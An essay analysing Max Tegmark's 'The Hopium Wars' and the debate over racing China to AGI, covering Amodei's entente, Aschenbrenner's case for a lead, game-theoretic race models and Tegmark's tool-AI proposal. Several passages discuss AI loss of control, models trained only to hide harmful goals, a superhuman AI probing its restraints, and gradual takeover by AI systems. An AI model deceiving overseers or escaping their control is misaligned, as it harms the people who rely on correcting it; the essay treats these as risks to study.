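# Max Tegmark's "The Hopium Wars" and the case against racing China to AGI

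## The case for staying ahead of China, June to October 2024

*The Hopium Wars*, also known as *The AGI Entente Delusion*, is an essay by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to prevent large-scale harm from powerful technologies. He published it on 13 October 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is widely debated. "Hopium" is internet slang that combines "hope" and "opium". Tegmark was answering a plan for the democracies to build the most advanced AI before China does and then use their lead to set terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed it earlier that month in an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made a longer and more alarmed case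 for an American lead. Tegmark replied that both sides would lose the race because nobody knows how to control the AGI they are racing to build.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several competing definitions. Tegmark uses one from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who defines it as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. It may soon follow AGI, because an AI that can do any cognitive task can also do AI research. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that fit human interests and that it keeps as it becomes more capable. If alignment fails and no other safeguard works, the result is loss of control, which means people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built.

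Export controls by the United States and its allies limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them starts at a disadvantage. The controls were already in force when Amodei and Aschenbrenner wrote, and China had begun to respond. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) lists Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for the domestic chip industry that Beijing announced in May 2024.

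### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and burdened with associations from science fiction, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thought in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026. It more than meets Legg's definition of AGI.

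Most of Amodei's essay describes what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. He is far less optimistic about politics, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health. Both sides of a conflict can use it, and autocrats want the better propaganda and surveillance it could provide. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

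His "current guess" at how to get there begins with a coalition of democracies gaining a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale quickly by training larger models on more computing power as fast as it can, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Tegmark considers scaling quickly the crux of the plan and interprets it as racing to build AGI. Export controls are also central to the plan, because slowing a rival widens the gap just as moving faster does.

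Once ahead, the coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries if they support its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would face a richer and better-armed alliance alone. He hopes they would eventually be better off taking the same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a fight with a superior foe.

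Amodei calls the prize an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, and for a while liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in his "end of history" thesis. Amodei grants that this did not last, and notes that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, which "very much didn't happen". He calls the new 1991 "eternal" because AI might let the coalition turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He thinks this would be very difficult, and would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments and unusually wise judgement about when to use the stick.

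In a footnote, Amodei credits the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, the American policy research organisation, and says the paper lays out roughly the strategy he describes. Tegmark accordingly writes that Amodei and RAND both call it the entente, though one paper would not have committed all of RAND to the strategy. No RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared since, so Amodei's few paragraphs are almost all there is to judge the 2024 entente by. RAND did later publish a rather different strategy, in Frelinger and Mueller (2026). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, and says explicitly that it is not a plan for winning the race.

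### Aschenbrenner's argument for an American lead

Aschenbrenner's case is far more detailed. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its makers, and on 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manuscript. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that he was also raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis. That thesis starts from the claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter thought this much too early, since the best models of mid-2024 failed at arithmetic with long numbers and scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles where people averaged 84%. Later models have made that evidence out of date. In the chapter on geopolitics, "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner assumes his fast timeline and works out what it would mean for war and peace.

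Aschenbrenner begins with the military argument. He thinks superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead is worth in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had had time to dig in. An attacker would normally need three or five times as many troops against such a defense. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. It consisted of guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights, none of them especially exotic.

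The comparison holds only if a lead of one to three years in superintelligence yields a lead of decades in weapons. Aschenbrenner bases this on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up the next, followed by an industrial boom in which robots multiply in factories. He concedes that unknown frictions could slow both. Amodei gives the frictions much more weight. He argues that experiments and building hardware take time and that data run short, and he expects AI improving AI to have a smaller effect than one might imagine. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a lead of a year or so to produce a rout on the scale of 1991.

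Aschenbrenner argues that even nuclear weapons would not save the loser. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of only months might be decisive. A dictator with that lead would also be secure at home, because a robotic police force that obeyed only him would leave no opening for a coup or an uprising.

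Aschenbrenner called export controls on China prescient but thought China could get round them by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Many people in 2024 believed that the controls, together with mediocre Chinese models, meant China would not be a serious competitor in AI. But Chinese factories could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the generation that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had used for its A100. He reckoned that Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse for the money, a penalty a state can afford. He expected the very largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips. A single trillion-dollar cluster might need 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States has.

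Algorithms mattered as much to Aschenbrenner, who credited them with at least half of AI progress. He thought the American lead in them could soon matter as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he judged security at the American labs so poor that Chinese spies could take the key ideas almost at will; he wrote that the essentials could be explained in an hour-long call. Spies might also steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and so skip the training. He therefore wanted the labs secured before anything else.

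Aschenbrenner's argument is about safety as well as power, and the safety part bears most directly on Tegmark. During an intelligence explosion, he writes, developers may have to slow down at critical moments. They might stop for six months to make sure of their systems, or move a large share of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. If its rival does not stop, a country two years ahead can pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. A country only two months ahead would end up four months behind, and if a few months can decide everything, it will rush rather than pause. A country can therefore "cash in" a long lead for caution. This makes lab security a safety measure too, since a theft that wipes out the lead also removes the chance to pause.

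Aschenbrenner calls the idea of agreeing with China to slow down "fanciful" because he thinks such an agreement would be unstable. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building more. If no country had any warheads, the first to build a few could dominate, and every country would have reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. He thinks an AI treaty on the eve of superintelligence would resemble that disarmed world, because a short secret sprint could bring permanent supremacy. Any government alert enough to fear the technology would also see what it could gain from it. His own figures weaken his argument slightly, since a cluster that draws 100 gigawatts would be hard to hide.

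Aschenbrenner does want an agreement, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. It should then offer China and other adversaries noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. He thinks they would accept because they would know they could not win. Werner doubted they would. He argued that a Chinese government that believed the winner would gain a decisive advantage would foresee another "century of humiliation", and might prefer to halt everyone's progress by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, seizing Taiwan if necessary. Aschenbrenner also sees this danger and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first. But adversaries would be tempted to strike before the outcome is clear, and so before he would make the offer.

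### Doubts about a Chinese crash programme

The whole argument assumes that the Chinese government will commit itself fully to the race. Aschenbrenner treated this as a planning assumption and expected Beijing to notice as revenues and data centres grew. The commentator Richard Hanania thought Beijing might well remain unaware unless Americans drew its attention. He writes in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* that governments seldom choose policies by calculating how to reach a goal, and that officials instead copy their peers abroad. His example is biotechnology, which China restricts more tightly than the United States does, although enthusiasts had long predicted that China, free of Western scruples, would breed genetically enhanced children. When the scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of a baby, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

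If Beijing behaves that way, the danger is that Aschenbrenner succeeds in Washington. American officials would come to see AI as a military matter, and Chinese officials would copy them. The short timetable makes this a bigger problem for his argument, because a country that has not started by 2024 has little time to catch up by 2027 unless someone alerts it to the need.

One analogy cannot settle how a government will treat a technology with obvious military uses, and the evidence from Beijing was mixed. Brakel (2024), who was policy director of Tegmark's own institute and hardly neutral, gathered some of it in *Panda vs. Eagle*. He reported that President Xi had written in June to praise Andrew Yao, an eminent computer scientist who had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Brakel judged that the cautious voices were winning for now, but he named Zhu Songchun among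 those resisting restraint. Zhu headed a state-backed programme to develop AGI, so China was already pursuing it to some extent.

### Where Amodei and Aschenbrenner differ

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the democracies to get ahead and then bargain from strength, and both take nuclear diplomacy as their model. Amodei's coalition grows by recruiting countries and keeps a role for private companies. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead and, as Brakel notes, expects its government to take control of AGI development by 2028. They also differ on the role of force. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* (2025) observes that Amodei's strategy combines "robust military superiority" with economic leverage. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, writes of a "decisive" advantage.

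Aschenbrenner is the more hawkish writer, but he would offer the loser milder terms than Amodei would. He would promise to leave the Chinese government alone, while Amodei hopes that AI services which autocrats cannot block or censor will help dissidents undermine them. Beijing might accept Aschenbrenner's offer, but it would have good reason to see Amodei's as a slow plan to remove it from power, and so to refuse the bargain on which the entente depends.

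Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei thinks control is assured. Aschenbrenner calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem and says failure could easily be catastrophic. Amodei writes that the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally good future. Tegmark says they share his fear and merely predict that they will not be the ones to lose control. Amodei's entente passage includes no step for controlling the coalition's own AI, because he was describing a world in which things go right. Aschenbrenner treats the lead itself as the safety measure. His argument works only if the leader is willing to use its lead to slow down when the pressure to continue is greatest, and if the time gained is enough to solve alignment, both of which Tegmark doubts.

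## Tegmark's argument that both sides would lose the race, October 2024

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both describe a race that somebody can win. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark tries to show that nobody can, so that the entente strategy harms the United States whatever one thinks of China. His argument has four premises:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. If both race, both will cut corners on safety to try to win.
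3. If AI companies keep scaling quickly, AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it.
4. AGI that nobody controls ruins the country that built it as well as its rival.

Tegmark calls the result a suicide race. He distinguishes it from an arms race, which at least leaves the winner ahead of its rival. In a suicide race, he writes, both sides suffer enormous losses once either of them reaches the finish line. An ordinary arms race can also leave both sides worse off than before, as *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* points out, but the winner survives to enjoy its advantage. People may call their contest a race and behave accordingly even when speed does them no good. Grace (2026) makes this point about AI in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She thinks going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish.

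Tegmark takes his moral from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The line does not quite fit his own definition, because if either side finishing the race ruins both, a country that drops out is safe only if its rival drops out too. One reader replied that the winning move is "agreement".

Tegmark offers little evidence that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, though the American atomic bomb, which led the Soviet Union to build its own, gives his claim some support. Supporters of racing mostly say that China will race anyway, which his premise does not address. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) responds to them by arguing that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, and that a country which holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to start one. Tegmark's claim about cutting corners is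 easier to defend. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes, so every precaution takes time that a less careful rival can use.

### Why Tegmark expects AGI before control

Most of Tegmark's argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone can control it, because otherwise winning the race would not be suicidal. He notes that expert forecasts had shortened from decades to years, but his argument doesn't depend on a particular date. He thinks AGI is proving easier to build than a copy of the human brain, much as aeroplanes proved easier to build than mechanical birds. Alignment, meanwhile, has proved harder than many researchers expected.

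Tegmark argues that much of what companies call alignment only trains language models not to say harmful things, such as slurs or instructions for making bioweapons, without training them not to want harmful things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views, which may only make him a better liar. Researchers also cannot properly measure or even define a language model's goals. The model learns to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to represent the goals of all the people who wrote its training text.

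Tegmark also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, in which a language model works with long-term memory, databases, code compilers and other tools. He calls research on controlling such systems so primitive that it is hardly a coherent field. One reader, however, thought a hybrid may be easier to watch, because a monitor can read everything it writes to its memory and inspect every call to its compiler. The reader thought this would probably contain an AGI but not a superintelligence, which limits its value if one soon leads to the other.

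He adds that the leading companies spend much less on control than on making AI more capable, though he gives no figures. Members of their safety teams had been resigning and complaining that this work was neglected. His research group at MIT had worked on AI safety since 2017, and based on that experience he thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a solution in time.

Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. If a company claims to have a plan that it must hide from competitors, he will say it is lying, because a company that loses the race is still better off if the winner can control its AGI. That conclusion is hasty, because a company could also stay silent for fear of speeding up the race. One reader who had written such a plan held back for this reason, explaining that describing in detail how to align these systems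 also means describing how to build them.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark then made his point more harshly, accusing the commission's report of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. His evidence shows that nobody knew how to control AGI in 2024, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody would work it out in time, which is the forecast he and Amodei disagree about.

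### When racing would still be rational

Several readers objected that Tegmark's conclusion does not follow even if he is largely right about the danger. One argued that even if an AI takeover is highly likely, racing could still be the best option for the United States if it is confident that China will pursue AGI regardless. In that case, the reader reasoned, racing would keep a small chance of a good outcome, since abstaining would not prevent anything.

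Some numbers show how far this objection reaches. They are an illustration made for this text, and the scores are invented. From the American point of view, AGI under American control scores 1, AGI under Chinese control 0.2, a world without AGI 0.8 and loss of control 0. A race always ends in AGI, and the United States wins it 70% of the time. The risk of losing control, *r*, is the same whoever builds. If the United States abstains, China builds AGI anyway with probability *q*. The expected scores are then:

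- Race: (1 − *r*) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76 × (1 − *r*)
- Abstain: 0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q* × (1 − *r*)

| Risk of losing control | Score for racing | Racing is better only if China's chance of building exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.684 | about 19% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.076 | about 93% |
| 100% | 0 | racing is never better |

The objection is correct in principle, since a 90% risk of disaster does not by itself rule out racing. Tegmark's conclusion holds whatever China does only if the risk is 100%, and he says "probably", not "certainly". But at 90%, an American president would have to be more than about 93% sure that China would not hold back. Few people could claim that in 2024, when the evidence on Beijing's intentions was mixed. Even *Against racing to AGI*, which finds racing unwise on purely selfish grounds, takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain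 to race. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a one-in-five chance of a Chinese project is enough to justify a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects that officials might accept a double-digit risk to avoid falling behind, which would not be irrational given these scores.

The calculation so far assumes that the risk is the same with or without a race, which Tegmark would deny. If haste makes AGI more dangerous, racing looks worse. Suppose China alone would run a 10% risk but a race raises it to 30%. The score for racing falls to 0.532, and the probability of China building AGI above which the United States should race rises from about 19% to 43%. If a race carries a 90% risk and China alone would run a risk below about 62%, the United States should abstain even when it is certain that China will build.

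A lead could have the opposite effect. Suppose the risk is 90% if China builds AGI, but only 50% if the United States wins, because it can use its lead to pause and work on safety. Racing then scores 0.356, and the threshold falls from about 93% to 57%. This is Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead. Tegmark cites him on timelines and on the danger of losing control, but does not answer his claim that a lead buys safety. This is the essay's most serious gap, since it concerns the one way trying to win might make AGI safer. Tegmark could have replied that a few extra months are no use to people who have no idea how to solve the problem, but he would have needed to support that claim.

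*In Defense of the Arms Races That End Arms Races* argues that it may make sense to start a race early if one expects to win it and a nastier race is inevitable later. That argument would help the entente if delay let more countries acquire the means to build AGI, but not if everyone who builds AGI loses control of it, no matter when they build it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Two months after Tegmark's essay, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued more fully in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is self-defeating. They write about superintelligence, not AGI in general, and take no position on how likely loss of control is. They start from two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end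 in disaster.

A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent an attack, because the project would be too large to hide. If the rival can steal the research, it may not need to attack, but then the leader has no lead. The rival might also hold off because it expects to win, but it would expect that only in a very close race, which leaves no time for safety. A lead long enough to pause in is therefore also long enough to provoke an attack, which is an answer to Aschenbrenner that Tegmark's essay does not give.

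They also argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage implies very rapid improvement. At that pace, methods that controlled one system may fail on its much more capable successor, and there would be little time to find new ones. Losing control would also do more harm, because a system able to defeat any army could defeat its owner's. This argument is stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Amodei, who expects slower progress and asks only for "robust" superiority.

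The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the United States might lose its own democracy by winning the race against China. The few people in charge of an AI that can overpower foreign states could also overpower their fellow citizens, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A race increases this danger because the project must be fast and secret, so the public has no say in it.

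Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their explanation of their example implies that each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those scores, holding back has a higher expected score than racing if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other side will hold back too.

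In another of their examples, which is far less reassuring, the United States is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers Chinese supremacy as bad as extinction. The chance of the worst outcome is therefore 10% if America races and 20% if it does not, so it races. It is 80% confident that China would hold back, but would have to be more than 90% confident to stop racing. The trust needed for a treaty therefore depends heavily on figures that nobody knows.

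Katzke and Futerman hope that verification can provide the trust. Countries find it easiest to control weapons that inspectors can distinguish from civilian technology and that are not integrated into the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that rivals could observe without learning much else. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

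### Models in which both sides race knowingly

RAND researchers have since worked out when each kind of dilemma arises. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that does not accelerate while its rival does has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

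(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. With a prize of 1, a second prize of 0.2 and a 30% chance that the slower country wins, it is 0.16. If the shared cost is lower than that, both countries accelerate. If it is higher, two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate, but if both are already accelerating, neither has a reason to slow down alone, so a great enough danger makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The model assumes that somebody always builds AGI, so it cannot test Tegmark's preferred outcome, in which nobody builds it until it is safe.

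*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race despite expecting a net loss, because they expect falling behind to be even worse. In its model, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This is bleaker than Tegmark's suicide race because it can happen even if no one is deluded. However, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game that ends in mutual sabotage and finds that adding cumulative existential risk can create conditions for cooperation.

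### The doubtful prize

A race might be a mistake even if control turned out to be easy. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* separates four claims that supporters of racing tend to treat as one: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. The post's main objection is that the advantage is probably not attainable. American forces were far stronger than their opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments they wanted. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War shows that better technology can destroy an army, but ruling or reforming a country is harder.

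If the winner has only a temporary lead, it must decide what to do before the loser catches up. Tegmark notes that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it also had a lead to protect, and he doubts that it would attack China. A long and dangerous standoff could follow instead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks the same question of anyone who expects to reach AGI a year or two ahead: "Then what?" Amodei's answer is to recruit allies while the lead lasts, but his offer to China works only if China expects never to catch up.

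### Permanent dictatorship

The commenter Noosphere89 thought the real disagreement was over which disaster to fear. According to the comment, Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25%. Noosphere89 suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is much more likely, perhaps 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Tegmark answered that building AGI would still be "crazy" without a convincing way to keep control. He wanted both countries to develop controllable AI and continue deterring each other as they do now.

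Another reader pointed out that a lasting human dictatorship requires humans to stay in control. If the chance of humans staying in control is only 10%, a 75% chance of dictatorship in that case comes to 7.5% overall. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous a controlled AGI would be and disagree only on whether humans will stay in control.

Fear of dictatorship also adds little to the case for racing. If Chinese-controlled AGI scores 0 in the illustration above, as bad as extinction, the thresholds move only from about 19% to 21% at low risk and from about 93% to 91% at high risk. A worse dictatorship worsens the outcome if the US abstains and China builds AGI anyway, but also if the US races and loses. The value of a world without AGI matters more. Anyone who scores it below 0.684 should race at a 10% risk even if China is certain to abstain. Tegmark therefore needs to show that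 people can live well without AGI, and he relies on tool AI for that.

### Plans for alignment and study in the laboratory

Readers also took up Tegmark's challenge. Noosphere89 proposed training AI on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before it becomes capable enough to deceive its evaluators. A commenter whom Tegmark addresses as Boghdan pointed to published sketches of plans, including one for keeping powerful AI under control even if its goals are bad. Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the proposal contained no theorems, proofs or quantitative risk bounds. Regulators demand such bounds for aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, he wrote, and a superhuman mind might look for weaknesses in its restraints. He added that talented researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had worked for years on keeping an AI aligned while it improves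 itself, and had not finished.

Noosphere89 agreed that the plan was incomplete but thought formal proof was neither feasible nor necessary, and preferred layering several imperfect safeguards. Noosphere89 also considered MIRI's failure weak evidence about groups that use other methods. Another reader doubted that any industry had ever claimed a proof of safety, as opposed to sufficient calculations and evidence. Tegmark can still reasonably ask for a number, since engineers can put a limit on a failure rate without proving a theorem. But he had first asked for a plan, and risk bounds are a much higher standard. He still has a good argument against releasing AGI yet, but the exchange does not establish that control will come too late.

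Some people might want to build AGI because they think it is dangerous. One commenter described developers who believe they can keep it in a secure laboratory, measure the threat and test ways to control it. They could use the results to decide which treaties to seek and how to enforce them. The more dangerous they think AGI is, the more they will spend to study it early, and warnings about its release will not deter them. Tegmark comes closest to answering this when he compares AGI with research that could cause a pandemic, where safety rules cover the laboratory work as well as the product. The comparison will persuade these developers only if they come to believe that AGI could escape from the laboratory.

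## Tegmark's alternative, tool AI, and its reception, October 2024 to 2025

Tegmark thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without AGI, which would make AGI easier to do without. In the last part of *The Hopium Wars* he defines "tool AI" as any AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. His examples include self-driving cars, energy research, customised education and the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize. He also includes the military AI of 2024, because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology. He proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI and allowing every tool that meets national safety standards.

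### Approval before sale

Tegmark models his proposed AI standards on the regulation of drugs and aircraft. An American company cannot sell a drug until it meets the Food and Drug Administration's standards, and the company must show that the drug is safe. The AI standards would be tiered, with little or no regulation of low-risk tools and much more of dangerous ones, much as the law regulates fentanyl more strictly than hammers. Tegmark thinks AI lacks such standards only because it is new and regulators have not caught up.

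AGI would fail the test for now, since nobody knows how to control it, and its makers would have to wait, like the maker of an unapproved drug. Tegmark expects this to draw money into safety research, because a company that learned to control AGI could profit greatly from it. By his definition a controllable AGI would be a tool, and in the comments he writes of "tool AGI". He is therefore proposing a pause that ends when somebody learns to control AGI. He says beneficial AGI will be worth the wait even if that takes another couple of decades.

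Tegmark wants companies to prove with numbers that they can control their AI systems. He writes that jet engines fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour, and that the risk of a reactor meltdown is below 0.0001% per year. An AI system that ran all year at the jet engine's hourly risk would have a yearly risk of almost 0.9%, nearly nine thousand times the reactor's. Tegmark does not say which standard AGI should meet. The reactor's seems more appropriate, because an airliner can land after one engine fails, but a loss of control over AGI may be irreversible.

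Either number would be hard to establish. Airlines can count engine failures over millions of flying hours, while nuclear engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, because meltdowns are too rare to count. One reader objected that AI has no comparable tolerances, and that scoring its trustworthiness would be like giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. If nobody knows how to produce the number, the standard works as a ban, however safe a particular system may be. Tegmark could fairly answer that being unable to calculate the risk is a reason to keep AGI off the market.

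Tegmark would restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its release, which could also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument from supporters of racing that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study, because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and to use as research assistants. If so, companies would have a strong motive to solve the control problem but fewer of the systems they need to solve it. Regulators could let them study systems just short of the danger point, but Tegmark does not say where that point lies.

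### What people would give up

Tegmark claims that, for now, AGI would add little to what tool AI can deliver. Amodei's hopes for medicine rest on the opposite view. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten by performing and directing nearly everything biologists do, not just by serving as a tool for analysing data. He believes a shortage of talented researchers holds discovery back. If he is right, better tools for the existing researchers will not bring the same gains.

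Others thought the difference might be smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (2024), an issue of his AI newsletter, noticed that the more concrete Amodei became, the more he seemed to describe a world in which AI was still a mere tool. Katzke and Futerman found it plausible that several superhuman but narrow systems could bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. Neither remark is evidence, and Tegmark doesn't estimate the difference. If people had to wait twenty years for cures that AGI might have found in five, many would die, so his argument depends on a high risk of losing control as well as on good tools.

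### What counts as controllable

A reader Tegmark addresses as Gordon agreed with the essay "until the Tool AI part" and would have preferred two separate posts. Gordon pointed to a long-running argument that tool AI only looks safer than other AI. Gaining power may help a system achieve almost any goal, and people can do great harm with a tool that obeys them. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a regulator would prohibit any system that lacked a quantitative guarantee. He added that governments already have rules about who may use controllable but dangerous tools, such as plastic explosives.

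Gordon was not satisfied with Tegmark's definition of "tool AI" because it does not mention agency. Most people think of a tool as something like a hammer, which does nothing by itself, but the definition would include an AI agent that works independently, provided somebody can control it in a sense Tegmark never specifies. Gordon suspected that "tool AI" was just a new name for what researchers already called safe or aligned AI, and that Tegmark's advice amounted to building AI safely.

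Gordon is right that the definition settles nothing, because it makes tool AI safe by stipulation and leaves open the hard question of which systems qualify. A policy can still work with such a definition, since "safe drug" is equally empty until a regulator specifies the trials a drug must pass, but Tegmark had not specified any equivalent tests for AI.

Narrow systems are easy to classify as tool AI. One reader cited AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as plainly controllable because it does only one kind of thing. Assistants that manage someone's daily affairs are much harder to judge, and companies have strong reasons to build them. The commenter Bogdan, whose name Tegmark spells "Boghdan", asked about o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model. Nobody could easily and confidently guarantee its safety, and the argument that it was too weak to be dangerous would not hold for its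 successors. Bogdan thought it a stretch to call the model tool AI, but excluding it might mean that the West abandons that whole line of development. Another reader was happy to include language models with tools and memory, if developers monitored them closely.

A commenter called Tamsin also objected that people could use a controllable assistant to build an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would presumably ban "fully unrestricted superassistants" and allow more limited ones. He then asked what standards Tamsin would propose, because many politicians wanted to know. With this concession, a perfectly obedient assistant would fail the standards if it obeyed a request to write the code for AGI. Regulators would have to judge what a tool can help people do as well as whether people can control it.

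Approving products one at a time could also miss a gradual takeover by AI systems that each do what their users intend, which *Against racing to AGI* lists among its catastrophic risks. Even if every system passed its safety test, competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions, until humans no longer steer the institutions they depend on.

### Why each country would hold back alone

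Tegmark argues that the United States and China would each forbid uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, so his plan does not need a treaty first. He points out that countries adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect themselves. Likewise, he argues, neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting one of its own companies build something that could overthrow it.

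International cooperation would come afterwards. Regulators would compare notes and harmonise their rules, making it easier for companies to export. The United States and China would then jointly press other countries to adopt similar standards, so that no company could escape them by moving somewhere with a weak or corrupt government. Tegmark likens this to *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, and colleagues.

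He calls the outcome a detente, after the easing of tension between the Cold War superpowers. He says both countries would prosper with tool AI, and would gain far more than either could by expanding its dominance to the whole planet, but he gives no figures. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so by that measure taking everything would make it four times as rich. To beat that within the couple of decades he mentions, tool AI would have to raise American growth to more than 7% a year. A government that cares most about being ahead of its rival also might not be content with growth that both enjoy.

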